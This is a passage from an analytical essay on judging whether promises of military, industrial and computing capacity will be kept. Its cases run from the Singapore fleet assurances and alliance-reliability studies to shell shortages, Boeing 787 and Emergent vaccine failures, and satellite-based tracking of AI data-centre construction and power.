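The 70-day figure comes from a paper by Britain's Chiefs of Staff Sub-committee (1937), written to answer questions from the Australian government. It allowed 45 days for the long route round Africa, 10 for preparations and 15 for refuelling and bad weather. The chiefs called this the maximum, which was reasonable for the voyage itself, but they included no time for Britain to decide whether it could spare the ships. A few paragraphs later they warned that, if the navy was already fighting Germany, "a very considerable period may elapse" before a fleet arrived. The defence plan for Singapore used the 70-day figure but left out this warning.

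That November, Arthur Percival, a staff officer in Malaya, wrote a paper warning that the fleet was unlikely to arrive within 70 days because of the situation in Europe, and his general forwarded it to London. The source is Percival's own despatch in *The London Gazette* (1948). As the commander who later surrendered Singapore, he had an obvious interest in showing that he had been right, but the despatch reproduces the conclusions he drew at the time. According to the despatch, the period for the fleet's arrival went straight from 70 to 180 days, but the minutes of a British–Australian meeting, *Record of Meeting held at Dominions Office* (1939), show that it was 90 days for a while in between.

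A longer wait also changed the defence that Singapore needed. If the garrison had to hold out for only 70 days, Japan's best chance was a quick attack on the island itself. If it had to hold out for 180, a Japanese army could land hundreds of miles to the north and fight its way down, so the British had to defend all of Malaya. In April 1940 the commanding general estimated that he needed about 40 battalions for this and recognised that he could not get them.

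In November 1938 Stanley Bruce, Australia's High Commissioner in London, asked about the fleet, and the Admiralty assured him that it would send seven battleships to Singapore even if Britain was at war with Germany and Italy as well. He passed the assurance on to his government with his own doubts. Colvin (1939), in *Admiral Sir Ragnar Colvin, First Naval Member, Naval Board*, told London that he was "vigorously confuting" Bruce's view in Australia. Colvin was the Australian government's chief naval adviser, but he was also a Royal Navy officer on loan, so he belonged to the service whose promise Australia was relying on.

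Six days after Colvin's message, the British prime minister, Neville Chamberlain, sent a telegram that Bruce later called a "bombshell". Chamberlain wrote that if Britain had to fight all three countries, the size of the fleet would depend on when Japan came in and what losses Britain had already taken. In June Robert Menzies, the new Australian prime minister, asked whether Australia could still assume that Britain would send a strong enough fleet "within appropriate time". In *Mr N. Chamberlain, U.K. Prime Minister, to Mr R.G. Menzies, Prime Minister*, Chamberlain repeated the March telegram and said that the assurance still held.

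Menzies had asked for and received a promise that nobody could check, because it gave no date or number of ships. Bruce asked better questions at two meetings in the following weeks. He wanted to know how many ships Britain would send and when, whether it had made a decision at all, and how long Singapore's supplies would last. At the second meeting, the British minister told him there was no definite decision or plan. Britain had, however, decided to keep at least six battleships or battlecruisers at home, and its ministers were reluctant to leave the eastern Mediterranean, where they had just made promises to Greece and Turkey. Neither DFAT's *Record of Meeting held in U.K. Prime Minister's Room* (1939) nor the minutes of the second meeting shows anyone asking what would happen if France lost a war with Germany, although the plan relied on French ships to hold the western Mediterranean.

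France surrendered a year later. On 28 June 1940, Lord Caldecote told Australia that Britain could not watch the German and Italian fleets and also send a fleet to the Far East (*Lord Caldecote, U.K. Secretary of State for Dominion Affairs, to Commonwealth Government*, 1940). He asked Australia to send troops to Malaya instead. Later that year London promised to give up the Mediterranean if Japan invaded Australia or New Zealand on a large scale, but by then it would have been too late to help Singapore.

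By then Australia had no quick substitute. Colvin had estimated in 1939 that the country could not have its own battleship until 1943. Britain did send two large warships in late 1941, but Japanese aircraft sank both on 10 December. The Singapore garrison held out for 69 days after the first Japanese landings in Malaya, almost exactly the period in the 1937 plan, and surrendered on 15 February 1942.

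### How often allies keep their promises

Singapore is one case, and people remember it because it went so badly. Political scientists' estimates of how often allies in general honor their commitments range from about a quarter of the time to about three-quarters.

In *Interstate Alliances*, Sabrosky (1980) looked at alliances whose members went to war between 1816 and 1965 and found that allies fought alongside their partners only 27% of the time. Most of the others stayed out, and some fought on the opposite side.

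Leeds, Long and Mitchell (2000), in *Reevaluating Alliance Reliability*, found that alliances were reliable 74.5% of the time in wars between 1816 and 1944. They read the treaties and coded what each country had promised, against whom and in what circumstances. They counted an alliance as reliable if its members did what the text required of them in that war, which might be to fight, to stay neutral or to do nothing.

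Whether an ally kept its promise can depend on the test used, as it does for Italy in 1914. Italy's treaty with Germany and Austria-Hungary was defensive, and Italy stayed neutral that August on the grounds that Austria-Hungary had started the war. It failed to fight beside its allies but arguably met its treaty obligations. Its decision to join the other side in 1915 is harder to defend. OpenAI's 20% pledge raised the same difficulty over which test to use.

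Berkemeier and Fuhrmann (2018), in *Reassessing the Fulfillment of Alliance Commitments in War*, also judged compliance by what the treaties required, and extended the period to 2003. They found that states kept their commitments about half the time, with a rate of 66% before 1945 and 22% afterwards. The pre-1945 figure is well below the 74.5% found for nearly the same years, so the choice and coding of cases can change the result by several points even when studies use the same basic approach.

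The studies only cover alliances that were tested by war, so these rates are not the chance that an ally picked at random would keep its word. Attackers prefer victims whose allies look doubtful. Suppose that in 80 of 100 alliances the ally would help 90% of the time, and in the other 20 it would help 30% of the time, which makes 78% overall. If attackers pick only four of the firm alliances and twelve of the doubtful ones, a study of the resulting wars would find that allies helped in 45% of cases. The firmest promises would hardly appear in the data because they had prevented a war. This may partly explain the low rate after 1945, when few states risked attacking a member of NATO.

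Selection can also work in the other direction. Governments negotiate treaties carefully and may refuse to sign ones they don't expect to keep, so looser promises, such as the Singapore assurances, could be kept less often than any of these rates suggest.

Most compute promises come due on a set delivery date whether or not anyone doubts the provider, so they do not have the attacker problem. A promise of priority during a shortage is more like an alliance, because the customer calls on it only when the provider has the most to gain from breaking it.

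### Checking soldiers and readiness

The most direct way to prevent ghost soldiers is a biometric payroll, which ties each pay record to a person's fingerprints or other physical features so that a commander can't invent a name. The United States paid for such a system in Afghanistan, the Afghan Personnel and Pay System. When the American command began taking its troop counts from the system in 2019, the reported size of the Afghan forces fell by about 42,000. Some of the 42,000 were probably ghosts, but others may have been real soldiers not yet enrolled.

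SIGAR and the Pentagon's inspector general found that the system's controls did not stop people from entering fictitious records, and that the system had no electronic link to the other Afghan personnel systems. Even a genuine record proves only that a person once enrolled, not that he is at his post today or would fight.

Unannounced inspections come closer to showing what a force can actually do. During the Cold War, NATO sent teams of officers from several member countries to air bases without warning, to see how quickly each base could get its aircraft armed and ready. The base had no time to borrow parts or staff from its neighbours, and the inspectors did not work for its commander.

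A test also has to resemble the real task. When General Curtis LeMay took over America's nuclear bomber force in 1948, its crews had excellent practice scores, but they had earned them at low altitude against targets that showed up clearly on radar. In January 1949 he ordered the whole force to simulate an attack on Dayton, Ohio, from high altitude at night. LeMay later wrote that not one aircraft finished the mission as planned.

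There is little evidence that inspections improve readiness as well as find faults. Russia brought back surprise inspections in 2013, and after the first one its generals reported slow alerts, poor gunnery and broken vehicles. In 2022, after many more inspections, its army still ran short of fuel and food on the way to Kyiv. An inspection that lasts a few days can test how fast a unit leaves its barracks without testing whether anyone can supply it for a month. An inspector who reports to the same ministry as the unit also has some of the same reasons to give a favorable report.

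Close and lasting contact may be the best source of information, though it is also the most expensive. American special forces trained their Afghan counterparts for 16 weeks and then stayed with them in the field. Lieutenant General Ken Tovo told SIGAR that living and fighting together gave the trainers "in-depth knowledge" of their partners. The units they trained became by far the most effective in the Afghan military. That could be because of the training rather than the contact, but the advisers still had more information about their partners than a form with five grades could provide.

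## How suppliers' production promises failed

Buyers of shells, aircraft and vaccines have planned on production that came late, fell short or turned out to be unusable. This happened even though a factory should be easier to judge than an army, because its machines stay in one place and anyone with access can count what it makes. To explain each failure, it helps to know what the supplier promised, what evidence the buyer had, what check would have exposed the problem, and what harm resulted.

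### Britain's shells in 1914–15

Britain entered the First World War with factories sized for a small peacetime army, and its guns began to run short of shells within weeks. In late September 1914, Sir John French, who commanded the British army in France, said he was receiving enough shells for each gun to fire seven rounds a day. His guns had been firing twice that, according to The National Archives (2015).

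According to *Armaments*, an extract from Lloyd George's memoirs (1933), the War Office, the ministry that supplied the army, had ordered 5,797,274 shell bodies for delivery by 29 May 1915 and received 1,965,232, about a third. The guns could fire even fewer, because a shell body is an empty steel case and factories had fitted comparatively few of them with fuses and explosive.

Lloyd George was not a neutral witness, since he took over munitions from the War Office in 1915 and was defending his own record. But The National Archives points out that a table kept by Sir Stanley von Donop, the general who lost the job to him, also shows contractors delivering less than they had promised. The table lists the ammunition ordered, expected and obtained from April to August 1915.

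Von Donop had little evidence apart from the contractors' promised delivery dates. He told the War Office's contracts branch what the army needed, and the branch chose the suppliers and managed the orders. If a delivery was late, he could do little except wait.

The dates were unreliable because the factories lacked almost everything they needed to expand. Few private firms had much experience making shells, and the state factories had cut their staff after the South African War. Army recruiters took skilled mechanics out of the workshops. Toolmakers couldn't keep up with demand for the special lathes used to turn shells, partly because some had dismissed workers when customers cancelled contracts. The Western Front Association's *The Munitionette's First Heavy Shell* also cites shortages of raw materials and a railway network split among more than a hundred companies.

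Factories also needed gauges, the precision tools used to check that a shell is the right size. In August 1916 an MP asked about London engineering firms that had put aside their ordinary work and installed special machinery to make munitions. He alleged that they had missed their delivery dates because the government had not supplied raw material, drawings and gauges (Hansard, 1916). The contracts in question were signed after May 1915.

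The War Office placed its orders only with established armament firms, because it thought inexperienced ones too risky. The established firms then subcontracted simpler components to other companies. The caution was reasonable, but the army ended up depending on inexperienced firms anyway, and had no direct dealings with them. To find out whether its suppliers could deliver what they had promised, the War Office would have had to count the lathes, skilled workers, gauges and fuses available for each order, and then check that no two orders needed the same ones. Nobody made a comprehensive survey of the labour supply until a trade magazine did so in March 1915.

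The shortage helped bring down the Liberal government in May 1915. Its military effect is less clear. Generals blamed it for failed attacks, but 1914-1918-online, an encyclopedia of the war, says they used it to rationalise their own failures.

### The European Union's million rounds

In March 2023 the European Union promised Ukraine one million rounds of artillery ammunition within a year. Member governments would give some from their own stocks and buy more together, and the EU would subsidise manufacturers to expand.

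The EU promised Ukraine one million ammunition rounds within 12 months, by March 2024. By the end of January 2024 it had delivered 330,000, mostly from existing stocks (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2024). By the March deadline it had delivered about 500,000, half of what it had promised (Kyiv Independent, *Borrell confirms EU delivery of 500,000 shells to Ukraine*). In November 2024, about 20 months after the promise, the EU's foreign policy chief, Josep Borrell, announced that it had reached one million (UATV, *EU delivers promised one million ammunition rounds to Ukraine*).

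The early deliveries were weak evidence that the rest would come, because they came from existing stocks and did not test the factories. Outsiders could not judge the factories' capacity either. Thierry Breton, the EU's industry commissioner, said that Europe could reach an annual capacity of a million shells within 12 months, but he declined to say what the capacity was at the time, according to DW's *EU plans 'war economy' bullet production to aid Kyiv*.

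Reaching that rate would not have produced a million shells in the first year anyway. If capacity had climbed steadily from 500,000 a year to a million, factories running flat out would have made about 750,000 along the way. (The starting figure is invented.)

Borrell (2024), in *Informal Foreign Affairs Council (Defence)*, admitted that Europe set the target without having identified its production capacities well. He defended the target as a way to create momentum, which it may have done. But a Ukrainian officer planning how many shells to fire in March needed a forecast, and a target meant to push factories harder is likely to be too high to use as one.

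Officials and manufacturers were still arguing about capacity after the deadline. The European Commission, the EU's executive, said that it had reached a million 155 mm shells a year. ICDS's *War and Industry* (2024), from an Estonian research centre, also gives a million, but for 155 mm and 120 mm rounds together. A group of European news outlets found lower estimates, which RFE/RL's *EU Shell-Production Capacity, Supplies To Ukraine Fall Far Short Of Promises* reports:

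| Source of the estimate | Rounds a year | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| European Commission, early 2024 | 1 million | 155 mm shells |
| ICDS, January 2024 | 1 million | 155 mm and 120 mm rounds |
| Estonian defence ministry, December 2023 | about 600,000 | EU shell production |
| Slovak industry source, mid-2024 | about 580,000 | 155 mm shells |
| Rheinmetall, January 2024 | about 550,000 | Western European makers, including Britain's BAE |

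Rheinmetall, a German arms company, wanted long-term contracts, so it had a reason to stress how little Europe could make. The Commission had a reason to show that its plan was working. The other two estimates are close to Rheinmetall's, so a million seems too high for 155 mm shells alone.

The official growth figures also conflict. Borrell said capacity had risen by 40% since the start of the war, to almost a million rounds a year, while ICDS says it had tripled. A 40% rise implies a starting point of about 700,000, and a tripling implies about 330,000. The two figures may use different start dates or cover different ammunition, but a planner would need to know which.

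It was also unclear which munitions counted towards the promise. Euronews (2024) described it as a million 155 mm shells, Borrell spoke of "ammunition rounds", and Agence Europe quoted Breton on a capacity goal of a million "shells and missiles".

Borrell, in *Foreign Affairs Council (Defence)*, blamed exports for the shortfall. He said Europe did not lack capacity, because about 40% of its production went to customers outside the EU. But if Europe could make a million rounds and exported 40%, only 600,000 were left for Ukraine and for EU armies refilling their own stocks. On Rheinmetall's estimate of capacity, 330,000 were left. The exported rounds could go to Ukraine only if someone bought out or broke the existing contracts, or placed better ones.

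Many factories were also waiting for orders, because manufacturers wanted long-term contracts before they invested and governments wanted to see proof of capacity before signing them. Nammo, a Finnish-Norwegian company, decided to triple output at its Finnish factory anyway, without orders for the extra shells. Borrell himself pointed out that factories with capacity still need orders before they produce.

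Even full order books would not have removed the shortage of explosives. A complete round needs a propellant charge to push the shell out of the barrel. The French company Eurenco said it could supply charges for up to half a million shells in 2024. Its customers included Rheinmetall, the French branch of the manufacturer KNDS, and Slovakia's MSM. RFE/RL notes that when companies announced higher production, they sometimes meant only the metal cases, much as with the British figures of 1915.

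Suppose three manufacturers can each make 300,000 cases a year, and all three buy charges from one company that can make 500,000. Each manufacturer can truthfully report capacity for 300,000, but together they can deliver only 500,000 complete rounds, not 900,000. A fire at the charge maker would stop all three. This is a common-cause failure, in which one event makes several providers fail together. Cloud contracts can have the same weakness. Anthropic's agreements with Microsoft and Lambda, for example, both involve Nvidia systems, so a shortage of Nvidia chips could delay both.

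Before announcing the target, the EU could have asked each manufacturer how many complete rounds it could make, subtracted exports and existing orders, and then asked the makers of powder and explosives how much they could supply. Manufacturers would have had reasons to keep some of this secret, but governments were their main customers and could have insisted on answers.

The effects of the shortfall are hard to determine. Camille Grand, a former NATO official, said that a lack of ammunition "played a part" in Ukraine's disappointing counteroffensive of summer 2023, but the counteroffensive took place well before the deadline. The severe shortage of spring 2024 came during a six-month delay in American aid. Ukraine's defence minister put the need at 200,000 shells a month, so the missing half-million rounds would have lasted about two and a half months.

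### Hidden suppliers behind the Boeing 787

The EU knew it did not have enough information about factories, whereas Boeing thought it had a system for monitoring its suppliers' work.

Boeing lost market share to Airbus in the late 1990s, according to *Application*, a case study of the 787 by Sodhi and Tang (2012). For the 787, a long-distance airliner launched in 2004, Boeing gave about 50 main partners far more of the work than usual. Some would design and build whole sections of the aircraft, with wiring and pipes already inside, and Boeing would join the sections in as little as three days. The partners also paid much of their own development cost, which they would earn back as Boeing delivered aircraft. Boeing promised airlines that the first 787 would arrive in May 2008.

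The 787 that Boeing showed the public in July 2007 looked finished but was mostly an empty shell, partly held together with temporary fasteners. Sections had reached final assembly without their systems installed, and Boeing's workers had to finish the suppliers' work, sometimes without complete records of what was missing. The 787 first flew in December 2009, and the first airline received one in September 2011, more than three years late.

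Boeing's evidence had come mainly from its partners. They and their own suppliers were supposed to report progress through a shared online system, but the smaller companies often entered late or inaccurate information. When that happened, neither Boeing nor its partners could see a problem until a part failed to arrive. Vought, which made part of the rear fuselage, hired another company to coordinate its suppliers and didn't tell Boeing. A buyer may therefore check its partner thoroughly and still miss a hidden sub-supplier that causes a delay.

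Fasteners, like the propellant charges, were a shared bottleneck. Every section needed specialised fasteners, but only a few companies made them, and those companies had cut capacity when aircraft orders fell after 2001.

The payment terms may have made the delays worse. Zhao (2016), in *Risk Sharing in Joint Product Development*, argues that the terms encouraged Boeing and its suppliers to delay deliberately. For example, a partner that expects another section to be six months late gains little by paying overtime to finish its own on time, because the aircraft can't be sold until both are finished. Zhao infers this from incentives, not from an admission by anyone involved, and inexperience and poor information could explain much of the delay on their own.

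Michel Baudin's blog (2017) summarises a case study in which many Boeing insiders objected to making partners bear development costs, partly because the aircraft's systems might fit together badly. Boeing could have checked its suppliers better by sending its own engineers to the lower-tier ones early and requiring each partner to build one complete section before Boeing fixed the delivery date.

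The delay cost Boeing billions of dollars in penalties to airlines, according to the trade magazine Lab Manager. Airlines had to keep older aircraft or find others.

Boeing responded by taking back much of the control it had given up. It sent engineers to struggling suppliers and in 2008 opened a centre near Seattle to monitor production around the world. In 2008 and 2009 it bought out the partners at two neighbouring plants in South Carolina, one of them Vought's. For a later aircraft, the 777X, it decided to make the composite wings itself. Ownership gave Boeing access to the factories but did not guarantee good work, and from 2021 the company stopped most 787 deliveries for over a year, partly because of small gaps between fuselage sections.

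### Emergent BioSolutions and the inspections that changed nothing

In May 2020 the US government gave Emergent BioSolutions, an American drug manufacturer, a $628 million contract to prepare for making Covid-19 vaccines. Emergent's Bayview plant in Baltimore was to make the active ingredient for the Johnson & Johnson and AstraZeneca vaccines. The buyers, unlike the War Office or Boeing, already had several detailed reports of the plant's problems.

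Most of the contract money, about $542 million, was for reserving production capacity at over $27 million a month. *Preliminary Findings from Investigation into Emergent BioSolutions, Inc* (House Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis, 2021) explains that Emergent set this fee by multiplying the number of batches it estimated it could make by a price per batch. The government thus paid for estimated capacity at a plant that had spent over eight years mainly on research and development. Emergent later told the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that the plant had been running "at full capacity for the first time" when contamination occurred.

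Inspectors reported problems before nearly every major decision. The dates below come from the 2021 memorandum and *The Coronavirus Vaccine Manufacturing Failures of Emergent BioSolutions* (2022), a report by the House Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis. BARDA is the federal agency that managed the contract.

| 2020 | What inspectors reported | What the buyers did next |
|---|---|---|
| April | BARDA found failing quality systems; the FDA found untrained staff and poor separation between products | The government awarded the contract on 24 May |
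| June | A government adviser rated staffing and compliance risks "significant"; both vaccine companies found weak contamination controls; the FDA said the plant was not ready for commercial production | Both companies signed detailed manufacturing agreements in July |
| June–July | BARDA made three "critical" observations | The government added $30 million, and commercial production of AstraZeneca's vaccine began |
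| October–November | Johnson & Johnson doubted the plant's readiness; Emergent lost seven AstraZeneca batches to microbes | Johnson & Johnson agreed to go ahead on 19 November |

In early 2021, material from AstraZeneca's vaccine contaminated a batch of Johnson & Johnson's at a plant run by Emergent BioSolutions. In April the government permanently ended AstraZeneca production there and paused Johnson & Johnson's until the summer. Even with only one vaccine at the plant, Emergent made about 225 million more doses after the restart that all had to be discarded, according to *Chairs Clyburn, Maloney Reveal that Quality Failures by Emergent BioSolutions* (2022), from the House Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis.

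The subcommittee put the total waste at about 525 million doses. Regulators released about 180 million, so roughly a quarter of what the plant produced was usable. These figures need some care because the subcommittee counted batches that Emergent stopped partway through and 60 million doses that expired in quarantine. The company and officials had earlier disclosed only 85 million destroyed doses, according to Fierce Pharma's *Emergent destroyed up to 400M COVID-19 vaccines, far more than previously known*. Emergent disputed the subcommittee's interim estimate of nearly 400 million, according to KFF Health News' *Emergent Factory Hid Vaccine Troubles From FDA, Congressional Report Finds*. The subcommittee had a Democratic majority and was investigating a contract from a Republican administration, but its case rests largely on emails and audit reports.

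Some findings apparently never reached the people making decisions. Robert Kadlec, the senior health official whose office awarded the contract, told the subcommittee that he had not known of the April findings beforehand. He had an interest in saying so, especially as he had previously earned at least $360,000 as a consultant to Emergent. But the vaccine companies had done their own audits, and they still accepted Emergent's plans to fix the faults and began production before it had fixed them all.

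The government could reasonably have reserved Bayview as a long shot, because thousands of people were dying every week, few plants could make these vaccines, and $27 million a month was cheap if it brought a working vaccine sooner. But it had no rule against starting commercial production, or counting Bayview's doses in a supply plan, before trial batches had passed and an inspector had confirmed the repairs.

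The government had some power to enforce such a rule, since the contract required Emergent to keep the plant ready to manufacture to federal standards. But the government began withholding part of the monthly fee only after the contamination. It paid $330 million in all and cancelled the contract in November 2021.

Emergent also hid information from inspectors. About an hour before an FDA tour in February 2021, employees removed bright yellow tags that marked two containers of vaccine as having a possible quality problem, then put them back that evening. The FDA still found serious faults on that visit, so the concealment does not explain why production continued.

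### When the buyer could act on what it found

The most successful of these cases, though not a full success, began in Britain in the summer of 1915, when the new Ministry of Munitions took over the War Office's unfinished orders. The ministry collected information about the country's factories and had the authority to use it.

Some contractors had cases but no detonators, and others had the reverse. Sir Glyn West's department at the ministry stopped trying to supply every factory in full and moved the available components to the contractors closest to finishing their orders. The ministry also switched heavy machinery from private work to munitions.

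In October 1915 the army received 1.2 million shells, none of them ordered by the ministry. Von Donop used this figure to argue that his own orders had solved the shortage. The National Archives gives the ministry more credit, for getting those orders delivered. Both accounts can be true, and no one can tell how many of the shells would have arrived without West's work.

New capacity took much longer. According to Von Donop, the first complete round from the ministry's own orders and filling factories came in April 1916, nearly a year after the ministry began. By late 1916, factories were making as many shells for the army's standard field gun in three weeks as they had in all of 1914.

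The ministry had wartime powers that few buyers have. A company renting chips can't make its supplier's other customers give up their transformers. If it finds that the supplier lacks parts for its order, it can usually only plan on less compute, buy elsewhere, or use any rights its contract gives it.

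## Whether the data centre is being built and powered on time

A company that rents chips can use satellite images to check progress on its provider's data centre. A large AI data centre usually takes more than a year to build, its cooling equipment is hard to hide, and local governments publish many of its permits, so an outsider can follow much of the construction without asking the provider.

### From satellite images to chips

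Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how to do this. The research organisation keeps a public database of large AI data centres, which it estimated on 3 December 2026 to cover 46% of the world's working AI compute. (The true share could be anywhere from 30% to 79%.)

The researchers start with leads from news reports, company announcements and social media. After reading that Amazon had data centres in Madison County, Mississippi, they searched images of the county for freshly cleared land, then compared the buildings there with an Amazon site they already knew in Indiana. Cooling units, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation distinguish a data centre from a warehouse.

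Free, low-resolution satellite images, available about every three days in clear weather, show when builders clear the land and put on roofs. Sharper, paid images show whether the cooling units are in place. Epoch AI assumes by default that a building starts operating 150 days after its roof is finished, or later if it still lacks cooling or power.

Permits can provide details that the images don't show. A data centre normally needs an air-quality permit for its diesel backup generators, which lists their number and size. The generators' total capacity often matches the site's peak power demand, but it can be much lower at the largest sites. Permit applications may also include blueprints and the number of planned buildings. In Texas, builders file expected completion dates with a state agency.

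Cooling equipment gives an estimate of power, because the electricity that computers use turns into heat. The researchers estimate how much heat each unit can remove from its type, its size and its fans, and then calculate:

- IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead
- Total facility power = IT power × peak PUE

IT power is the power the computing equipment uses. The cooling overhead allows for heat from other sources, such as lighting. Peak PUE (power usage effectiveness) is the ratio of the whole site's power capacity to its IT power. Epoch AI's default is 1.2 for companies such as Google and Amazon and 1.4 for others. At a Google site in Omaha, the method estimated 210.5 megawatts of cooling from seven towers with two large fans each. The towers' water flow, as listed in a permit, converts to about 212 megawatts.

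Electrical equipment provides a second estimate of a site's power capacity. At xAI's Colossus site in Memphis, the local utility said a new substation would supply 150 megawatts. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* infers about the same capacity for another substation of similar size, which is consistent with the utility's plans.

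The researchers calculate the number of chips by dividing IT power by the power each chip needs, including its share of the servers and network. They usually have to guess the chip model from the owner's recent purchases. They then convert the total into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would have the same peak speed.

Epoch AI expects an estimate of IT power to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value 80% of the time, so an estimate of 100 megawatts means roughly 71 to 140. Where Epoch had another figure for comparison, its cooling model gave 77% to 118% of that figure, but Epoch had tuned the model partly on those cases. Mistaking one kind of cooling for another can cause a larger error. Epoch once estimated 1.5 gigawatts for a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, which was unrealistic for a building of its size, because it mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers.

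### Eight buildings in Abilene

The best-documented example is an eight-building campus in Abilene, Texas. The developer Crusoe built it, Oracle installs the chips and OpenAI uses them. Epoch AI had six estimates of total power per building, from 139 to 190 megawatts, and settled on 147. About 103 megawatts of that is IT power, a figure Crusoe reported. Crusoe also disclosed that each building holds 50,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips, or about 2 kilowatts of IT power per chip. Each chip has about 2.5 times the computing power of an H100, so a building is equivalent to about 127,000 H100s.

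Eight buildings have 824 megawatts of IT power, or about 1.2 gigawatts of total power. Both figures are public, and a planner who compared them as if they measured the same thing would wrongly conclude that almost a third of the campus was missing.

Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* gives the evidence for each stage:

| Date | Main evidence | Estimated IT power |
|---|---|---|
| 31 May 2024 | Images show land clearing | 0 |
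| 26 September 2025 | Building 1 looks finished; Crusoe says days later that the first phase is live | 103 MW |
| 24 December 2025 | Completion date for Building 2 in a state filing; images fit it | 206 MW |
| 24 March 2026 | Buildings 3 and 4 look complete, but few cars are parked there | 206 MW |
| 23 May 2026 | A month after Oracle said that 200 MW was running | 412 MW |
| 10 September 2026 | Oracle tells investors that it has delivered six buildings | 618 MW |
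| 1 November 2026 | Buildings 7 and 8 estimated from the pace of Building 3 | 824 MW |

Judging from images whether a building is operational can lead to large errors, as it did with Buildings 3 and 4. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026), published on 17 April, counted both as operational and put the site's total power at 0.6 gigawatts. Five days later Oracle said that only 200 megawatts was running, which matches the IT power of two buildings. The newsletter version of *OpenAI Stargate* gives 0.3 gigawatts but still says that four buildings were working. Anyone who relied on the 0.6 gigawatt figure that month would have expected twice the compute that was there.

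The September figure is the firmest. It comes from Oracle, so it isn't independent evidence, but Oracle gave it to investors, who can sue a company for misleading them. The November figure is much weaker. It assumes Building 8 would take seven months to go from one stage of construction to operation, because Building 3 had supposedly done so by April. The same record now dates the start of operation at Building 3 to late May, which makes the interval eight months and moves Building 8 to late November. Oracle had not confirmed the last two buildings by 25 November, according to Kern (2026), in *Texas’ First Data-Center Permit After The Freeze Went To SpaceX’s $24B Starbase*.

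### How long construction takes

Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) found that, among the sites it tracked in 2025, going from the start of construction to 1 gigawatt of total power took 1 to 3.6 years. The one-year figure was xAI's own projection for an unfinished site. Abilene took about 16 months from land clearing to its first working building and, if the November estimate is right, about 29 months to pass 1 gigawatt.

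The same article forecast that Abilene would reach 1 gigawatt in July 2026. That takes seven buildings, and Oracle had delivered only six by 10 September, so the forecast was too early by at least six weeks and probably by about three months.

The starting point matters when comparing build times. Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More* gives 12 months for Abilene's first two buildings, because it counts from the start of vertical construction instead of land clearing. (It also takes Crusoe's word that both were working in September 2025, whereas Epoch AI dates the second to December.)

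Builders may also be getting faster. SynMax, which sells satellite analysis, studied 138 US projects due in 2025. Its *Data Center Construction Trends* (2026) reports that the median build time had fallen by five months and that large sites were no slower than small ones. But this applies only to projects that have started construction. Epoch AI also leaves out planned sites until construction has started and the site has a good chance of being completed. A relying party that uses either set of times as a base rate for a newly announced project will be too optimistic, because many announced projects never start construction.

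### Why power often sets the date

In most American markets it takes 18 to 24 months to build the shell of a data centre, but the average wait for power is four years, according to Lovely (2026), in *How Long Does It Take to Power a Data Center?*, who takes the second figure from the property company JLL. Different public records can reveal a delay, depending on what the site is waiting for:

| What the site needs | Where to look | What may remain unknown |
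|---|---|---|
| Grid connection | The state utility commission's case files | How long the work will take after approval |
| Transformers | Images of the substation; utility statements | Whether missing units are on order |
| Gas turbines or engines | Air-quality permits | Whether the machines have a delivery date |
| Gas supply | Pipeline filings with the federal energy regulator | Whether the supplier has reserved enough gas |

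Oracle's campus in Port Washington, Wisconsin, is going up faster than its power line. In September 2025 the local transmission company asked the state utility commission to approve the line. The company then filed 564 more documents, some of which changed the route, and the commission was no longer sure what it was reviewing. The commission closed the case a year later without a decision, so the company had to apply again. TechRadar's *Why Oracle’s 1.3GW Project Lighthouse may not see full power until 2029* notes that two buildings were enclosed by then.

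Oracle had planned to open the campus in the second half of 2027. Aterio, a research firm, now thinks partial power is most likely around December 2027 and full power around October 2028, according to ServerNews' *Крупный ИИ ЦОД Oracle в Висконсине не хотят подключать к электросети*. If the commission is slow, those dates become June 2028 and April 2029. Photographs of the buildings would not have shown this delay, but the case file was public.

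A place in the queue for a grid connection is very weak evidence that a data centre will be powered on time. Kern reports that large users have requested 474 gigawatts from the main Texas grid, more than five times its record demand. Texas now requires applicants to disclose duplicate requests and prove that they control a site. A signed connection agreement is better evidence than a place in the queue.

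Some developers avoid the wait for a grid connection by generating their own power. The developers of a project near Midland, Texas, plan to have its own supply ready for an unnamed AI company by the end of 2027, and a grid connection could follow as early as 2029 (EconoTimes' *Vistra, Diamondback and Helix Target 486 MW for West Texas AI Campus*). On-site gas turbines also supply part of Abilene's power.

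But on-site plants can be delayed too. Manufacturers will not deliver some turbines ordered in 2025 until 2028 to 2030. At OpenAI's site in Shackelford County, near Abilene, the first air permit allowed 709 megawatts of gas engines, less than half of what the campus needs. Texas then stopped issuing such permits for about two months. It did not issue the replacement permit, for 620 engines and 2,582 megawatts, until November 2026, according to Cleanview's *Texas Clears the Way for OpenAI's 2.6 GW On-Site Gas Power Plant*.

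Turbines need fuel as well as a permit. In *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled*, Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026) used pipeline filings to move their estimate of first power at Project Jupiter, an OpenAI site in New Mexico, to 2029.

### The estimate that 40% of projects might be late

In April 2026 the Financial Times reported a SynMax estimate that almost 40% of US data-centre projects due that year were at risk of finishing more than three months late. The newspaper's examples included OpenAI's sites in Shackelford and Milam counties, Texas. It described Abilene as on track, according to a summary by Delfineo (2026).

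SynMax watches for land clearing and the first structures, then estimates a site's opening date from how long earlier projects took. Tom's Hardware's *Analytics group signals possible delays at 40% of AI data center construction* says these estimates were checked against permits, public statements and interviews. But SynMax's *You Knew Before the Financial Times Did* describes its analysis as purely observational, with no permit reviews or interviews. Perhaps the Financial Times did the extra checks. The discrepancy matters because a model that uses only images could miss a problem such as the power line at Port Washington.

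SynMax published a few of its estimates. One project, due on 30 June 2026, had no structures until March, and SynMax's median estimate was April 2027. Another with the same due date was still cleared land in April, and the estimate was December 2027. The method can also show that a project is ahead of schedule. For example, SynMax expected one building due at the end of 2027 to open in May 2027.

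The companies rejected the report. OpenAI said its building programme was "on schedule", Oracle said every data centre it was developing for OpenAI was on time, and SB Energy said the same of the site it is developing at Milam. None of the statements Tom's Hardware quotes includes a date, so they are hard to check.

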